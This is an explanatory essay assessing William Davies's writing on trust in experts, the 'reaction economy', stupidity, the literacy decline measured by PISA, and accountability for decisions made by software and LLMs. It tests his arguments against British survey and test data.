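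Davies gives the example of a meeting he attended in 2016, at which Tower Hamlets council in east London consulted parents about its centres for young children. The council had already decided to close nearly half of them and to cut £4.5 million from children's services. An activist turned the meeting into a campaign and emails circulated, but it had faded by December. Davies thinks such exercises teach people that one family's gain is another's loss, and that parties like Reform exploit this belief. He cites international studies that link local cuts to support for the radical right. The link is a correlation, as he says, and the places with the deepest cuts were often poor already.

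He also finds a gap in Jäger's theory. Donald Trump's second administration has carried out far more of its programme than the first did, so intense politics can produce results, though in Davies's view it does so by weakening democracy. In July 2026 he wrote a London Review of Books essay on the economic ideas of Andy Burnham, who was prime minister by late August. In it he dates Britain's present economic bind to the winter of 2021–22, when shortages of goods and workers pushed up prices as the country reopened after the pandemic. This is a more ordinary economic explanation than anything in *Nervous States*.

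### Have people stopped trusting experts?

Davies says that expertise has been losing credibility, especially since the 1990s. One of his supporting figures is that in 82% of countries, less than half the public trusts the media. But his history is about experts other than journalists, and British surveys measure trust in the two groups separately.

Ipsos telephoned 1,022 British adults aged 16 and over between 5 and 11 November 2025 for its *Veracity Index 2025* (2025). Interviewers read out types of people and asked whether respondents "generally trust them to tell the truth, or not".

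| Group | Trusted to tell the truth, 2025 | Long-run change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 82% | up 12 since 1993 |
| Scientists | 81% | up 18 since 1997 |
| Civil servants | 52% | up 27 since 1983, but down 13 since 2019 |
| Television newsreaders | 45% | down 18 since 1983 |
| Journalists | 26% | up 7 since 1983 |
| Politicians | 9% | down 9 since 1983 |

On this measure, trust in scientists and professors rose during the decades in which Davies says expertise lost credibility. Ipsos interviewed people face to face in most years before switching to the telephone in 2020, so small changes mean little, but the switch probably does not explain a rise of 18 points. Trust in politicians was already low and has halved, while trust in journalists has been low throughout.

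Official statistics are also widely trusted. NatCen, a social research institute, surveyed the public in late 2023 for the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official figures. Of those who gave a view, 87% trusted the Office for National Statistics (ONS), 83% thought official statistics were accurate and 72% thought ONS figures were free from political interference. Trust in the government was 31%, down from 42% in 2021, according to Civil Service World's *Public confidence in ONS remains high as trust in civil service dips*. Almost half of the people who distrusted the statistics said that politicians misrepresented the figures, the Jersey Evening Post reports.

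The 87% somewhat overstates trust in the ONS, because it leaves out everyone who answered "don't know", and about a quarter of respondents had never heard of the organisation. People's behaviour may also reveal more than what they tell a pollster. In October 2023, while NatCen's survey was under way, the ONS suspended its usual employment estimates because too few households were answering its Labour Force Survey. People ignore surveys for many reasons, but a low response rate is a problem for a statistics office even if the public trusts it.

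A better defence of Davies's thesis is that people can believe scientists are honest without letting their findings settle an argument. *Trust in scientists* (Duffy, Cohen and Morini, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It found that 63% of people in the UK had high trust in scientists, but that trust depended less on whether scientists seemed expert than on whether they seemed to be "on the side of people like them". Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* reports that 71% of Green supporters felt that scientists were on their side, compared with 60% of Labour, 50% of Conservative and 32% of Reform supporters. The political divide was widest over climate researchers.

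This fits well with Davies's historical argument that experts could settle disputes only while they seemed impartial. Much of the electorate now doubts that they are. The Ipsos figures also give some support to his point about inequality. In households with incomes under £25,000, 75% trusted scientists and 70% trusted judges, compared with 88% and 86% in households above £50,000.

Despite these gaps, most people in every group trust scientists. Ipsos found that even among Reform supporters, 68% trusted scientists to tell the truth, while only 30% trusted civil servants. However, Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* (2026) reports that people see scientists less positively than before the pandemic and are more doubtful that science makes life better. The British evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in *Nervous States*: trust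 in politicians has fallen, while trust in experts remains high but increasingly varies by party.

### What to do about feeling in politics

Reviewers praised Davies's diagnosis in *Nervous States*. The philosopher Julian Baggini (*Nervous States by William Davies*) thought the book stood out for trying to understand the assault on reason while others only lamented it. Jupp (2019), in *Review of Nervous States*, applauded its ambition in linking the decline of older kinds of expertise to new digital and economic powers. Neither judgement is about the book's remedies, which are its least developed part.

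Davies wants politicians to listen to people's fear and pain rather than simply give angry people more facts. He hopes that people can find common ground in what all bodies share, such as illness, the need for care and the knowledge of death. He also recommends "less speed and more care", and suggests that science's great virtue is its slowness rather than its cleverness.

People's feelings can conflict. Residents may be afraid of the asylum seekers in a nearby hotel, while the asylum seekers are afraid of the residents protesting outside. A council that listens carefully to both groups still has to decide what to do, and it will need facts about crime and housing that both might accept. Even a shared physical threat did not produce agreement in 2020, when Covid endangered everyone but people were soon arguing about lockdowns and masks.

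Davies gives part of the answer in *Nervous States*, where he says that emotions, including anger, can be reasonable if people have time to put them into words. On this view, listening comes before the decision and does not replace it. A resident who has time to explain may turn out to be angry about a closed surgery or a housing queue, problems a council can do something about. But he says little in the book about where such conversations would happen or who would pay for them.

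In his more practical essay on *Hyperpolitics*, Davies argues that democracy needs reasons for people to leave the house and places where they can meet, and that Britain has been closing those places. An estimated 1,000 children's centres, 30% of the total, had shut by 2018. Later studies found that children with access to them did better at school and went to hospital less. A government could budget for rebuilding local institutions. Davies adds that it matters who rebuilds them, since Reform already runs several councils and tends to arrive promising both more money for libraries and lower taxes.

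## Reactions, reading and handing judgement to machines

In *Nervous States*, Davies argued that emotions can be reasonable if people have time to put them into words. Since 2023 he has been writing about businesses that collect emotions before people put them into words. He calls what they collect a "reaction". He introduced the idea in the London Review of Books essay *The Reaction Economy* (2023) and developed it in *Reaction value* (2024), an article for sociologists.

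### What Davies means by a reaction

A reaction is an immediate response that other people can see or record, such as a like, a laugh or a shocked face on film. Davies contrasts it with judgement, using the example of a restaurant. A critic thinks about the meal and gives reasons that ought to make sense to other diners, and readers trust the critic for having stood back from the experience. A diner who grimaces at the first mouthful has only reacted, and the grimace is convincing because there was no time to think.

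Many reactions serve as feedback. Facebook introduced its "like" button in 2009 and a set of six emoji "Reactions" in 2016, then added a "care" emoji during the pandemic. Market researchers had tried like and dislike buttons on audiences in the late 1930s, but radio stations, unlike platforms, had no built-in way of hearing from their listeners. Much of this feedback contains almost no information. A thumbs-up in a WhatsApp group mostly confirms that the message arrived, so people worry more about silence. Davies saw the same worry at work, where universities fear a low response to the National Student Survey even more than bad marks, because a department with too few responses disappears from the league tables.

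Reactions are also something to watch. In one famous YouTube video, the twins Tim and Fred Williams listen to Phil Collins's 1981 song "In the Air Tonight", apparently for the first time. A video like this makes money roughly as follows:

1. The twins pick a song that many of their viewers know well, and film their own faces while it plays.
2. The drums come in about four minutes into the song, and the camera records the twins' astonishment and delight.
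3. They post the video. Viewers watch it, like it, comment and share it, and YouTube records what each of them does.
4. YouTube's software uses these records to predict who else might watch, and recommends the video to them. It has had ten million views.
5. YouTube sells advertising around popular videos and gives successful channels a share of the money.
6. Other people copy the format or film themselves reacting to the reaction, which gives the platform more to record.

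Davies is more interested in why people watch than in the advertising. He thinks viewers have heard the old songs too often to feel much themselves, so they borrow the feeling from someone hearing one for the first time. The listener's face also seems to prove the song is good without anyone having to argue for it. This idea descends from Bentham's hope that the body might contain a measure of value.

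The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Ten million views don't show why people watched, and some may simply have liked the twins. Davies also concentrates on naive listeners, though plenty of reaction videos feature singing teachers or musicians who keep stopping the song to explain how it works, which is fairly traditional criticism. He does accept that some critical judgement survives in reactions.

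Davies is good on the problem of fakery. The more people value a spontaneous response, the more reason others have to stage one, and viewers of TikTok pranks keep arguing about whether they are real. One of his historical examples supports this better than he realised. He wrote that Charles Darwin, an enthusiastic photographer, had used the new camera to capture fleeting expressions. A reader, Richard Carter, wrote in to say that Darwin took none of the photographs in his book on emotion and that cameras were then too slow to capture such expressions. Some of the pictures showed an old man whose face a French physiologist had fixed in position with electrodes. In others, a photographer put on exaggerated expressions for his own camera.

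### Reaction chains

Davies calls it a "reaction chain" when people react to one another's reactions. At the 2022 Oscars, Chris Rock made a joke about Jada Pinkett Smith's shaved head, and her husband, Will Smith, went on stage and slapped him. Commentators spent days reacting to the slap, then to each other, and then to the people who hadn't yet said anything.

Trolls start such chains deliberately by upsetting one group to amuse another. Davies noticed the same logic in politics that autumn, when the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced a budget that nearly caused a financial crisis. A conservative commentator tweeted that squealing from the left would only convince ministers that they were right. Davies, who had recently deleted his Twitter account, nearly rejoined to call this idiotic, although that would have been the kind of reaction the commentator was describing.

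Davies takes the idea of feedback from cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines steer themselves, but he muddles its terms. In *Reaction value* he describes positive feedback as a signal to carry on and negative feedback as a signal to change. To engineers, negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it switches off the heating in a warm room. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and howls. Reaction chains are positive feedback in the engineers' sense, which would have served Davies better than his own definition because it explains how a row can keep growing when most of the people in it want it to stop.

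His remedy comes from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, for whom to act is to start something unpredictable. Revenge is predictable, so it keeps a chain of reactions going. Forgiveness is also a response, but an unpredictable one, and it lets both sides begin again. Davies calls digital platforms "anti-forgiveness machines". In the later article he also mentions ignoring the troll, a humbler way of breaking the chain that may work on a stranger looking for attention but not on a chancellor.

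In *On Left paranoia*, Davies argues that an influencer who tells an audience that someone is lying to them gains followers, and so has reason to make a wilder claim next time. He argues more generally that life through screens makes people more paranoid than print, broadcasting or meeting in person did. People get used to things that seem to reach them directly, and lose patience with the imperfect work of editing and reporting. They also come to see themselves as wholly innocent and their opponents as wholly bad, a habit the psychoanalyst Melanie Klein called "splitting". His account of influencers is plausible, but the comparison with print needs more support than he gives it, since newspapers and pamphlets also spread plenty of conspiracy theories.

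In October 2026 Davies announced the book *The Reaction Economy: Searching for Humanity in an Age of Screens*, due in April 2027. In her endorsement, the political theorist Wendy Brown says the book is about how reaction has displaced "the acting subject" and become a source of profit and power.

### Stupidity as a social problem

Davies returned to Arendt in "Stupidology", a 2025 essay for the magazine *n+1* about Donald Trump's second administration. *The critique of pure idiocy*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, reproduces several of its main passages. Davies wants to take stupidity seriously without diagnosing anyone's brain, so he treats it as a fault of social systems. The organisational researchers Mats Alvesson and André Spicer had already shown that stupidity can help an organisation run more smoothly by keeping people from asking awkward questions. Davies thinks the Trump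 administration's version is different because it uses force to attack universities, public health and market data, which help people understand the world.

Arendt's part in the argument begins with Immanuel Kant, who defined stupidity as a lack of judgement and thought it incurable. For Kant, judgement is the ability to see whether a particular case falls under a rule. No further rule can supply this ability, because someone would have to judge when that rule applied. Writing after the Second World War, Arendt thought stupidity in this sense had become everybody's problem, intellectuals included, so it could not be a defect that some people were born with. People had stopped using their judgement, whether or not they were capable of it, so they might start using it again.

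Davies then asks what allowed them to stop. His answer begins with Hayek's argument that markets organise a society's knowledge. If prices settle the collective outcome, nobody needs to judge anything beyond their own wants, and a stupid person can do as well as a clever one. Davies finds the same promise later in the claim by Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, that with enough data nobody would need theories, and in the economist Abhijit Banerjee's championing of randomised trials as a substitute for experts' hunches. Finally, on platforms, a claim only has to get people to like and repeat it. Here Davies borrows the political scientists Nancy Rosenblum and Russell Muirhead's point that older conspiracy theories explained too much, while the new ones explain nothing and rely on the fact that "a lot of people are saying" them.

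This is unfair to Hayek, who valued markets partly because they make use of what a particular person knows about a particular place. A shopkeeper deciding whether to stock umbrellas is using judgement. It is also unfair to Banerjee. Somebody has to decide what a trial should test and whether a result from Kenya will hold in India, and trials have shown that some expensive programmes didn't work when experts were sure they would. The criticism fits Anderson better, since he did say that theory was obsolete.

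There is also a gap between the two halves of the essay. If a government imposes stupidity by closing things down, markets and platforms did not cause it, though they may have weakened resistance to it. Davies is at least consistent about data. He objects to replacing arguments with numbers, so he can also object when a president attacks the people who produce the numbers.

### When did the literacy crisis start?

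Davies's interest in judgement leads naturally to reading, because someone who cannot follow a long argument will struggle to judge it. *The Right Words in the Right Order* (2026), his October essay for *The Ideas Letter*, begins with results from PISA, the test that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives to 15-year-olds in dozens of countries. He reports that reading scores across the OECD peaked around 2012 and have since fallen by the equivalent of a year and a half of learning. Enrolment in humanities degrees in the United States has fallen since about 2010.

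People usually blame smartphones and, more recently, large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to write, summarise and converse. Davies says LLMs have upset assumptions about reading and writing faster than any other technology. They automate comprehension as well as writing, so a student can now avoid reading the book as well as writing the essay.

He nevertheless thinks the trouble began earlier. He follows the education scholar Gert Biesta, who argued that during the 1980s and 1990s policy makers stopped talking about "education" and began talking about "learning". Education involves a teacher, a subject and a purpose, whereas an individual can learn anywhere and at any age, and proves it by being able to get things done. Literacy became a measurable skill of using information to complete tasks. The OECD set up PISA in 1997 on this basis and defined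 reading partly as a means "to achieve one's goals". Governments went on to promote financial, media and political literacy, and the word became less associated with literature. Davies concedes that these policies may have helped disadvantaged children.

He is equally wary of the reaction against LLMs, though he welcomes much of it. Universities have gone back to handwritten exams, and the University of Chicago Law School has banned digital devices from its classrooms. Some literature professors now argue that reading should be a struggle, and one suggested that teachers should struggle with great books in front of their students. Davies compares all this to the Arts and Crafts movement, which celebrated handwork in the age of the factory. He worries that people will contrast frictionless machines with a golden age that ended in 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and he asks when that golden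 age is supposed to have been. Difficulty is in any case a poor measure of a book's worth, since texts such as insurance policies are also difficult.

The PISA figures do not fit his explanation very well. The OECD's average reading score barely moved between 2000 and 2012. Pupils who took the 2012 test were born around 1996, so they had spent their whole school lives under the policies Davies describes, yet they scored at or near the peak. Scores fell afterwards, as teenagers were getting smartphones.

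Davies could answer that the older change left reading vulnerable to phones, because if pupils learn that reading is a way of getting information, they have little reason to go on reading once a phone offers a quicker way. Scores should then have fallen most where schools embraced targets and testing. England did so enthusiastically, while Finland has no national tests until the end of upper secondary school. Yet between 2012 and 2022 Finland's average reading score fell from 524 to 490, and England's only from 500 to 496. England's 2022 score is probably a little too high, because too few schools and pupils took part, but not by enough to explain the difference.

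Other evidence is more favourable to Davies. According to an *Aeon* essay quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily (2026), the proportion of Americans reading for pleasure on a typical day has dropped by over 40% in 20 years, a period that began before the iPhone. The essay also reports that Denmark and Finland were the only countries in the OECD's latest survey of adults where literacy had improved over a decade. Most of those adults left school long ago, so the schools of the 2010s can't be the only cause. Phones could be another, but so could anything else in adult life.

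The case against phones is also uncertain. Heer (2026), in *Is It the Phones?*, quotes the philosopher Lorna Finlayson's conclusion that researchers have so far found little correlation between using digital technology and the harms attributed to it. Finlayson adds that this may be because the technology does good as well as harm. Still, the timing of the fall in test scores fits phones better than it fits a change of educational philosophy in the 1980s.

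Davies has a stronger case about what universities and governments count as reading. But PISA can't support that case, because it measures the practical skill that he says displaced an older idea of reading. A fall in that skill is bad for everyone, but it doesn't show when people stopped reading novels for their own sake. He also makes the OECD's definition sound narrower than it was, since it included reflecting on texts and taking part in society.

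Two days before the essay came out, Davies questioned the focus on screens in a Substack post, *What if it's not all about 'screens'?* (2026). About half of young people in the UK listen to audiobooks, so they haven't necessarily given up on stories. He also describes a friend who, instead of reading reports before meetings, uses AI to turn them into podcasts in which two artificial hosts banter about the contents. An audiobook keeps all the author's words, whereas the friend relies on software to select what is important and can't tell what it left out without going back to the report.

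### Who answers for a machine's decision?

Davies wrote about automated decisions before he wrote about LLMs. In *Reaction value*, he calls it frightening that digital systems can exchange data and act on it without anyone looking at it. Software manages gig workers this way, and computers have set prices in financial markets too fast for anyone to deliberate over them. Critics can object only after these decisions have taken effect.

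It was always risky to defend human judgement by saying that machines can't judge, and by 2026 it is a bad argument. LLMs can weigh considerations, give reasons for a verdict and change it when someone points out a mistake, often better than the person who would otherwise have decided. If Kant's test is whether one can apply a rule sensibly to an unfamiliar case, LLMs pass it much of the time.

Davies's case doesn't depend on that argument, because he takes from Arendt the idea that people stopped judging regardless of their ability. The loss would be just as real if machines judged better. The Cosmos Institute's *A World Unobserved* makes a related point about individuals. Someone who adopts an AI summary's conclusion may be unable to say later what would change their mind, and nobody can reason with a person in that position.

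The better argument is about who has to answer for the decision. Suppose a delivery company's software dismisses a driver. The software may well be fairer than the old depot manager, who had favourites, but the driver still needs to know the reason. The driver also needs to reach someone who can reverse the decision and has something to lose if it was wrong. In the terms Davies took from Boltanski, a dismissal without reasons is violence, whoever or whatever carries it out. An LLM could explain the dismissal very well, but the driver can't sue it or vote it out of office.

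This argument allows software to make some decisions. If software reads cancer scans more accurately than a radiologist, most patients would want the software, and the hospital can answer for having chosen it. But the person in charge must do more than approve whatever appears on the screen. The hospital needs staff who can understand why the software failed, and the delivery company needs a manager who can read the driver's file. Davies's friend with the podcasts could be willing to take responsibility for what his meeting decides, but he would still have trouble if a colleague asked him about a paragraph the two hosts had skipped.
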